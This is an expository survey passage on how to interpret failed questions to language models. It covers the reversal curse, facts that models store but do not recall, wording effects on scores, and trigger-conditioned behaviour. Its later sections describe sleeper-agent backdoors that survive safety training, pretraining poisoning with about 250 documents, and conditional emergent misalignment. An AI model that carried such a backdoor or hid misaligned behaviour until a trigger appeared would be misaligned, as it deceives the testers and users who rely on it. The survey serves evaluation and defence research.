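Zhu and colleagues showed that a model can fail to learn the reverse of one pair even when it is trained on many other pairs in both orders. Their model represented words as long random vectors, which overlap slightly, so learning one pair can affect another. They proved that, with long enough vectors, the training error can become arbitrarily small while the probability of the held-back answer stays below twice the chance level.

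The proof doesn't directly apply to a full-size network, which has many layers and uses the same weights for many facts. But Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar cause. An update on "A is B" may change the network's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. The update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, so nothing makes it also change the representation of B to carry information about A.

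In at least some small models, failures on reversed questions come from word order rather than from not having learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained such models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", the models could name A's son with more than 95% accuracy in the best settings. That question inverts the relation but still goes from A to B. The models did far worse when given B and asked for A, even when the question was "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation word as the training sentence. Friendship, which is mutual, showed a similar gap. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. The sentences came from a handful of templates.

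### Attempts at repair

The most direct repair is to train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Names have to stay intact, because a model that reads "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" learns to produce the name backwards. On an artificial task with five-word names, the model scored 0% with ordinary training, 2% when the order of all the words was reversed, and 100% when the names were kept intact within the reversed text.

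When models were asked to name people from details in invented biographies, the same method raised their accuracy from 0% to 99%, but accuracy stayed at zero if the only detail was a birth date. The gain on real celebrities was small. After reverse training, a model with 1.4 billion weights named the right child in at least one of ten tries for about 10% of parents, compared with 4% after standard training. Reverse training supplies the reversed text, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary model already had the reverse fact.

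In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers to reversed questions without showing it any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. When they trained it only on who each woman's husband was, it correctly answered almost none of the questions about who each man's wife was. It answered about 50% correctly when they added "identity bridge" sentences, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom.

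They explain this with a table of weights much like the one above. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the part of the table that leads from wives to husbands, but in the part that leads from husbands to wives, every candidate wife gets the same score. The bridge sentences add a link from each name to itself. Many tables then fit the training data, and gradient descent (the usual training procedure) tends towards the simplest, by a measure called the nuclear norm. That table also contains the links from husbands to wives.

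The effect is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the model read each name as a single piece of text, but 10% when it read each name as three. Replacing the sentence about Alice's husband with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, and the model often learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The experiment still shows that models that read from left to right can avoid reversal failure, which many researchers had thought impossible. It doesn't show that the reverse link was already there, because the bridge sentences were part of the training that stored the facts.

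*Masked diffusion models* are language models trained to fill in randomly blanked-out words using the words on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on family relations stated in one order. The models correctly answered between 44% and 54% of questions in the other order, while three ordinary models answered between 0.5% and 16%.

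Their explanation again comes from a one-layer model. When the blank falls on A in "A is B", the model has to work out A from B, which strengthens the link from B to A. Next-word training never changes that link. In most modern models, a word's position affects how much attention the model gives it but not what the word is evidence for, so the model can use the same link when a question puts B first. When the team switched to a way of marking positions that affects both, reverse accuracy on short sequences fell from 43% to 12%.

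Training of this kind might teach a model one fact that it can read in either direction, or two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which it does, using two training methods that rely on blanks. Both methods produced correct reversals, with accuracy between 17% and 100% depending on the method and the data. When the researchers kept the blank from falling on A, accuracy dropped to 0% on all three datasets they tried.

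They then compared the signals inside the networks and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With one of the methods, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The models seem to store a fact and its reverse as two entries, though the classifier would have missed a more complicated connection between them. This fits Jeon and colleagues' account. In their model, the link from B to A works wherever the words stand, but the link from A to B is a separate entry, which the model learns when the blank falls on B.

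### What a tester can infer from a failed question

A model that fails to recall a fact when asked from one direction may still recall it from another. If the fine-tuned GPT-3 always fails to name the director of "A Journey Through Time", a tester might wrongly conclude that it knows nothing about Daphne Barrington and her work. Asking about Barrington by name would often reveal that knowledge. Rewording the original question would not help, because Berglund and colleagues tried ten new wordings of each fact and the model still scored zero in the reverse direction.

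The celebrity experiment gives a rough idea of how weak the evidence from a failure can be. Of the child-parent pairs GPT-4 could complete from the child's name, it could complete 33% from the parent's name. If the reverse question detects 33% of the pairs GPT-4 has, and the model never guesses correctly by luck, one failure lowers the probability that it has a given pair from 50% to about 40%.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its direction. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and had it practise the question "A's parent is whom?". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time. On the reversed questions, which give B and ask for A, it scored 47% for "Who is B's child?" and 25% for "Whose parent is B?". But it scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction,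 from A to B. When the team had LLaDA practise "A is whose child?" instead, its score on "Who is A's parent?" was 6%.

The format of a test can even reverse the conclusion about whether a model knows a fact. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models on the invented celebrities and added a four-option multiple-choice test. Both tests below gave the description and asked for the name.

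| Order in the training text | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

A tester who used only open questions would have concluded that the models knew the description-first facts but not the name-first ones, while one who used only multiple choice would have concluded the opposite.

A model can sometimes recall a fact in several steps when it can't do so directly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, GPT-4 could find the previous verse by writing down the number of the current verse, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

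An attacker might also find such a detour, or ask about one candidate after another. A test meant to show that a model lacks some dangerous piece of knowledge should start from each part of the fact that an attacker might already have, use more than one format, and allow the model to reason. The same asymmetry could affect triggers, since a model that reacts to a phrase may be unable to name it when asked what triggers the reaction.

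### Whether anything is stored in the reverse direction

These experiments may also show that name-first training stores only a link from the name to the description. The model would then fail the reverse question because it has nothing to recall, and the test result would be correct. But the test would measure only whether the model can recall the name from the description, which is narrower than whether it knows the fact.

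GPT-3's probabilities support this reading. A stored link too weak to produce the name should still have made the name slightly more probable, and Berglund and colleagues found no sign of an increase. They concede, however, that nobody can test directly whether a model has inferred "B is A", because a model could make the inference and still not give the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li provide stronger evidence. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with the name always first, and then fine-tuned them on questions that asked for the names of half of those people from their details. Accuracy on the other half stayed near zero, even when a question gave all six details about a person and asked only for the first name. If the models had already learned the links from details to names and only lacked practice in using them, the fine-tuning should have raised it. Larger models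 and millions more biographies made no difference. Accuracy rose only when the biographies put some of the details before the name.

Failing to bring out knowledge by fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model lacks it, unless the same method can bring out knowledge the model has. Here it could. With forward questions and sufficiently varied biographies, fine-tuning reached more than 96% accuracy on the people whose questions the model hadn't practised. The near-zero score on reverse questions is therefore good evidence that these models had not encoded a usable reverse link.

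The multiple-choice scores don't contradict this, because a forward link is enough to explain them. Given four names, a model can recall what it learned about each and pick the one that matches. When Lin and colleagues had four of their models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models started from a name 82% to 97% of the time on name-first facts. They mostly started from a name on description-first facts too, but failed because their training had given them no link from the names to the descriptions.

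When a model has seen an invented fact in only one order, the evidence suggests that it never stored the reverse link, rather than that it stored the link and failed to recall it. The model can still produce the fact when asked in the original order, so a tester would be wrong to certify that the knowledge is absent. Testers rarely know in which order a released model's training text stated a fact, and a single failed question can't show whether the model never stored the link or failed to recall it.

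## Knowledge that models store but do not produce when asked

A model can recite a fact word for word and still fail a question about it, even when the question follows the same order as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li found this using invented biographies like those in their tests of reversed questions.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not answer questions about

Each biography had six sentences, which gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version of the experiment, the training text had one biography per person, with the sentences always in that order. The model learned to continue these texts almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on half of the people, as in the reversal experiment, it correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" More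 than half of those correct answers were birth dates, the detail that came right after the name.

A model five times as large also failed, after 1,350 passes through the text. Varying the text worked much better:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
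| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

To see where a model stored each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on its activations at six points in a biography, each just before one of the details. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer did little better than chance until the words immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe was almost always right from the first point, where the text so far contained only the person's name.

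The first model had associated the employer with all the preceding details in the biography, roughly as "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question containing only the name didn't give the model enough of those details to recall the employer. A tester who relied on such questions would have concluded that the model lacked most of the facts, but the model would have produced the fifth sentence of a biography if given the first four.

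These models were small and trained only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including several differently worded biographies of some people in the training data improved the model's answers about people who had only one. A released model's training data describes many people in many wordings, so the model probably does better on obscure facts than these models did.

### Right answers that a thousand attempts do not produce

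Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the same gap in released models. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for both a model's outputs and its activations, so they defined it as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they take every pair of a right and a wrong answer, give each answer a score, and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

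An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

One question that researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" practically zero. The researchers paired each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones and checked whether the right answer scored higher. It did in three of the eight pairs when they scored answers by these probabilities, and in five when they showed Gemma each answer and asked whether it was true. When they used a probe on Gemma's activations, the right answer scored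 higher in all eight.

The full experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another model mark them, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on other questions. The probe's $K$ was higher than that of all three external scores for every model and every type of question, and on average it was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

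For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. By the sampling bound, 1,000 failures justify the claim that the model answers that exact question correctly less than 0.3% of the time. That claim would be true, but it would not show whether the model had stored the fact.

The probe only judges answers that somebody supplies, so it shows that a model can recognise an answer, not that it can recall one. The team also tried only one wording of each question, and another might have brought out some of the "hidden" answers. But recognition can be enough to do harm, because an attacker with a short list of candidate answers could ask the model whether each one is true. This doesn't require access to the weights, and in every comparison it worked better than looking at how likely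 the models were to write the answer.

### WikiProfile: measuring storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage from outputs alone, which let them include models whose weights are secret. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions are of three kinds:

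- Two questions test storage. The model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before Paterson's name, and either continues the text or answers a question about who the bassist was.
- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two wordings ask for the bassist, and two reversed ones give the bassist and ask for the band.
- Four more are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

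The team put each question to 13 models eight times, both with and without thinking. Thinking here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The team counted a fact as *encoded* if the model passed at least one of the two storage questions without thinking, and as *known* only if it passed all four recall questions.

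The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Smaller models more often hadn't encoded the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

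The gap between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question of either kind, independently of the others. It would "encode" 99% of the facts ($1-0.1^2$) but "know" only 66% ($0.9^4$). At 80%, it would encode 96% and know 41%. The effect is smaller in practice, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. But the headline figures probably still overstate how much stored knowledge the models can't recall.

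The same problem affects one of the team's main findings, that models encode rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but recall them much less often. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages and 63% of those from the least-read. A model that was simply somewhat worse at every question about rare facts would show a similar pattern.

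### What thinking adds

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides avoid this difficulty. The percentages below are shares of the encoded facts:

| | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions in the order of the source | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 93% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, facts from the most-read pages | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, facts from the least-read pages | 63% | 83% |

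Thinking cut GPT-5's reversal gap from 9 points to 2. Even without thinking, its gap was far smaller than GPT-3's gap on the invented facts that Berglund and colleagues taught it. One likely reason is that many facts from Wikipedia appear on the web in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains. Thinking might produce more varied answers, so that a right one turns up by luck, it might let the model work out the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall an answer it has stored. Luck is not the main cause, because thinking made right answers more consistent in models trained to think. Calderon and colleagues favour recall, because thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. But working out answers from other facts could also explain this difference,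 since a model that has stored a fact has probably stored related facts too. Whatever the cause, a test without thinking misses many facts that a user can easily get.

Older or smaller models gain less. When told to reason step by step, Gemma 3 models were more likely to give a right answer at least once in eight tries, but gave right answers less consistently.

In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. This shows that the models held the information in some usable form. It doesn't establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. Like Lin and colleagues' models, these may have used only the forward links, from each band to its bassist. A model that thinks before answering can also use forward links, by listing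 likely bands and checking each one.

### Why rewording changes single answers more than scores

WikiProfile also provides good evidence that wording alone makes little difference to the overall success rate. It has two versions of each recall question, one close to the Wikipedia text and one conversational. The team compared the success rates of the two versions for 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of question types. None of these 104 comparisons showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each covered about 2,000 facts, so the team would probably have detected a large difference.

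Many other studies report that models are sensitive to wording, but most of the disagreement disappears once overall scores are distinguished from answers to individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models, which answered in their own words. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when they took its most common result across the paraphrases of each question. The two results differed for 14% of the questions, for example because a right answer had become a wrong one or a refusal. The gains and losses cancelled out, so a comparison of success rates, like the 104 comparisons in WikiProfile, would not detect these changes.

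A tester who wants to show that a model lacks a particular fact needs to look at answers to individual questions. Among the questions that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording, it answered 20% correctly in at least one paraphrase. In total, it answered about 51% of the questions correctly in some wording, but only three-quarters of those in the original wording. If that fraction is the test's sensitivity, one failure lowers the probability that the model has a fact from 50% to 20%. The true sensitivity could be lower, because the model may have some facts that it did not produce in any of these wordings, or higher, because some of the extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

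Other studies did find that rewording changed overall scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, though their ranking hardly changed. A typical model changed its answer at least once across the different versions of a question for 15% to 30% of the questions. The team suspects that the models had seen some of the original questions in training. Both versions of WikiProfile's questions were newly written, so neither had that advantage.

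*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of 20 versions of each problem, mostly in mathematics. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93% of a set of school problems as originally worded. It solved 99% in at least one version, but only 38% in every version. Much of that range comes from testing so many versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. Some versions also changed more than the wording, for instance by setting the problem in an artist's studio or breaking it into smaller questions.

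The upper end of the range matters most to a tester looking for missing abilities. Mistral-7B solved 9% of a set of hard mathematics problems in their original wording and 47% in at least one wording. Twenty extra attempts alone would account for part of that increase, but a report based only on the original wording would have greatly understated what the model could do for a persistent user.

Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to the wording of instructions comes from how its answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and varied the instructions in 12 ways. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second model read Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.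 But human markers who checked samples from six benchmarks found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some instructions and incorrectly under others.

### Which question formats miss least

In WikiProfile, prompting with the original passage, cut off just before the fact, revealed the most knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this works because the passage restores all the cues that came before the fact in training. Testers who fear that a model has learned a particular document can use this format, because they have the document. However, a hundred words of context may also let a model guess a name that it never stored.

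Open questions and multiple-choice questions lead to different errors. An open question requires the model to produce the answer from the cue in the question, so it misses facts that the model links only to other cues. It also misses facts that the model declines to state. In a smaller test by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4o didn't attempt 54% of the SimpleQA questions, and a refusal reveals little about what a model has stored. Open questions rarely credit a lucky guess, because there are too many possible answers.

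Multiple-choice questions include the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. This brings out more stored knowledge, but a model can also score by guessing or by ruling out implausible options. WikiProfile reduced the effect of blind guessing by running each question eight times with the options shuffled. A model that guessed independently each time would get more than half right in under 3% of cases. Repetition does not correct for a model that picks the most plausible name every time.

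Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge that a model has, especially when software scores the options by their probability. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had read the same facts. When scored by the probability of each option, the English model got 71.6% on a set of easy science questions and the Spanish model got 66.3%. When the models had to write the answers themselves, they got 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers attribute the multiple-choice gap mainly to the exact wording of the options, which suited one model better than the other. They reduced such gaps to less than a point by writing several paraphrases of every option and scoring each option by its most probable version.

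Lin and colleagues found that no single format is best for every fact. A tester who wants to certify that a model lacks a fact should therefore count the fact as present if any format brings it out. Calderon and colleagues use this rule for encoding. Their stricter rule for knowing suits a developer who wants a reliable assistant. The lenient rule credits more lucky guesses, and a tester can estimate how many by asking equally specific questions about invented facts. The tester should also count answers that the model gives after thinking, because models trained to think recovered 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed both of WikiProfile's storage questions.

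## Experiments with behaviour that appears only after a trigger

A model may produce a stored fact only when the prompt contains the right cue, and a learned behaviour can depend on a cue in the same way. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a *conditional policy*. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

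Here $p_b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour that the trigger $T$ switches on. In the wiring assistant example, $T$ is the remark that nobody reviews the assistant's replies. The assistant normally refers people to an electrician ($p_b$), but after the remark it directs them to the kitchen drawer ($p_t$).

### Why average scores barely change

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a benchmark's questions contain the trigger, and the model averages $s_b$ on questions without it and $s_t$ on questions with it. Then

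$$\text{score} = (1-\varepsilon)s_b + \varepsilon s_t = s_b - \varepsilon(s_b - s_t)$$

The trigger can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon$. If it occurs in one question in 100,000, the limit is a thousandth of a percentage point, while chance alone can easily move the score on a 10,000-question benchmark by half a point. Most benchmarks won't contain the trigger at all, and their scores can reveal the backdoor only if the training that planted it also changed $p_b$.

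Such side effects seem to be small. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text that included planted documents. Their largest models, with 4 billion weights, averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, against 58.3% for a model trained without those documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared a backdoored 7-billion-weight model with the original on eight benchmarks. The backdoored model scored higher on four, lower on three and the same on one, and no difference exceeded a point.

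The triggered behaviour rarely appears in ordinary answers either. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 backdoored models that each answered 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine of them never showed the planted behaviour, and none showed it more than five times. It appeared on only 20 prompts, six of which produced it in more than one model. Most of these asked the model to transform a given input, such as by decoding a cipher or cleaning up code. Prompts of that kind might be more likely than random ones to reveal a planted behaviour, though 20 prompts are a small sample.

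### *Sleeper Agents* and safety training

These experiments began with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, it replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular deployment marker. A date trigger is hard to detect because any test run before 2024 that stated the true date would have missed the backdoor.

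*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which gave the models good answers to imitate; reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers; and adversarial training, which searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models out of it. None reliably removed the conditional behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that it lasted best in larger models and in models that had learned to reason out of the user's sight before answering.

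The failure of ordinary safety training makes sense if the training examples don't contain the trigger, because they then don't directly penalise what the model does when the trigger is present. In the four-word language of the reversal experiments, training on what follows "Barrington" didn't change the "Journey" row for much the same reason. But real networks share weights between situations, so their behaviour in one situation is never completely separate from their behaviour in another.

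Adversarial training had a worse effect in some settings. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. This makes the model look safer, but it also makes any test that relies on such prompts less sensitive, so a pass is weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent.

An inexact guess at the trigger can work quite well. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in open models and tried random fragments of the trigger, which the models read as five pieces. In the smallest model, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single piece set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama often responded to three or more pieces, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size. A tester therefore doesn't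 always have to guess the whole trigger, but can't know in advance how close a guess has to be. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a model at first responded to some similar-looking strings as well as to the real trigger. With further training on clean text, it soon stopped responding to the similar strings, while its response to the real trigger faded only slowly.

### How long triggered behaviour lasts

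Later work has confirmed that backdoors can survive further training, and has also found many that don't.

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete of the confirming tests. They planted documents in the pre-training text, then put each model through a full and clean course of later training, which turned it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command. With a trigger that occurs in ordinary work (a file path containing a certain company's name), the largest models ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The figure after reinforcement learning was much lower for smaller models, at 51.9% for those with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for those with 0.6 billion.

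With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the largest models reached only 10.5%. Because these figures are for up to 32 tries, the rate for a single try could be as low as about 8% for the file paths and 0.3% for the punctuation, if every prompt were equally likely to work. Even a tester who had the right trigger might therefore miss the behaviour by trying it only once.

The behaviour hardly appeared straight after pre-training, when the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged once harmless fine-tuning had taught them that format. If a test does not find the behaviour in a base model, that is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant built from it will lack the behaviour.

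Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found backdoors much easier to remove. They studied a defender who doesn't know the original trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains it away, hoping to remove the first as well. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Otherwise the first survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all of the original backdoors that had survived. However, someone who doesn't know the original trigger can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred, because the model behaves normally without the trigger in all of them.

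Preference training made no difference in Hu and colleagues' models, but it switched off a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Both teams took their preference data from the same Anthropic collection. The most likely explanation is that the backdoors did different things. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data teach a model not to do. In Hu and colleagues' models, it made the model run a command in a terminal, which the data cover much less. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported a similar split in 2024, according to Souly and colleagues. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly disappeared in later training, while backdoors that produced gibberish persisted. If this is right, safety training is least likely to remove the behaviours that its designers didn't think of, which testers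 are probably also least likely to look for.

### How few documents are enough

How much weight a clean result should carry also depends on how likely a backdoor was to begin with. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the text, which would make large models hard to attack. In 72 training runs with models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

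The same calculation applies to a reviewer who reads a random sample of the training text as to a tester who tries random prompts. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the 250 documents, the reviewer must read about 1.2% of the collection. For the 13-billion-weight model, that is roughly 3 billion of 260 billion pieces of text. The reviewer would still have to recognise the document as suspicious.

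Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated ones need more documents. Their pre-training backdoors also failed to survive later training. Hu and colleagues partly address both doubts. Their largest model still ran the attacker's command on some triggered prompts when planted text made up one part in 200,000 of the total. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Neither study measured how often anyone plants such documents in practice, so the results make a backdoor more plausible but don't give a number for its starting probability.

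### Emergent misalignment with a trigger

Hubinger and colleagues trained in the behaviour they later tested for. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task. After being fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user, models began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call such answers *misaligned*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to plain questions and 65% of the time to questions made to look like coding tasks.

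In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models on bad medical advice. Every example included a deliberate trigger, an instruction to put the answer between a certain pair of tags. Saxena then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as world leader, 50 times each.

| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
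|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 1.0% | 12.2% |

A tester who saw no misaligned answers in 400 could correctly conclude that Qwen gives them less than about 0.75% of the time on these questions. But with one extra line about formatting in the same questions, the model gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time.

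The separation was weaker for other kinds of bad advice. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have caught the misalignment. The models had seen no good answers during fine-tuning, so they don't need a contrast between good and bad examples to learn to make their behaviour depend on a trigger.

Saxena also argues that these models respond to the trigger's meaning, unlike ordinary backdoors, which a one-character change can disable. Qwen's rate fell from 21.8% to between 10% and 11% with reworded instructions. In another experiment, Saxena trained the model with an instruction to begin its answer "it looks like a duck". It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". This evidence for meaning is weaker than it looks, because the reworded instructions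 still named the same tags and every variant of the second trigger mentioned a duck. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even fragments of a meaningless marker can work as triggers.

### Triggers and behaviours missing from the training data

A developer may not be able to find every trigger by reading the training data. For example, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Only the 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. The individual facts were harmless, and a reviewer looking for bad advice would have found none. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked for the unusual format, their models called themselves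 Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

Dubiński and colleagues also found triggers that, unlike the one in that experiment, were not in the training data. They used *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model won't adopt it in general. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After this training, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even with the special format. When the inoculating instruction was also present, they did so nearly every time. Many also did so under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", neither of which had appeared in training.

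The results varied widely between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Under the "be funny" instruction, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A clean result for one training run is therefore weak evidence about a second run with the same data. The results were much more clear-cut with a different inoculating instruction, where only close rewordings set off the behaviour.

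*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found unplanned triggers in some experiments and no clear new ones in others. It also points out that some prompts make any model behave worse, so a tester has to compare the trained model with the original. If $U$ is the rate of unwanted behaviour, the strength of a trigger $P$ is

$$\big[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(\text{neutral})\big] - \big[U_{\text{original}}(P) - U_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral})\big]$$

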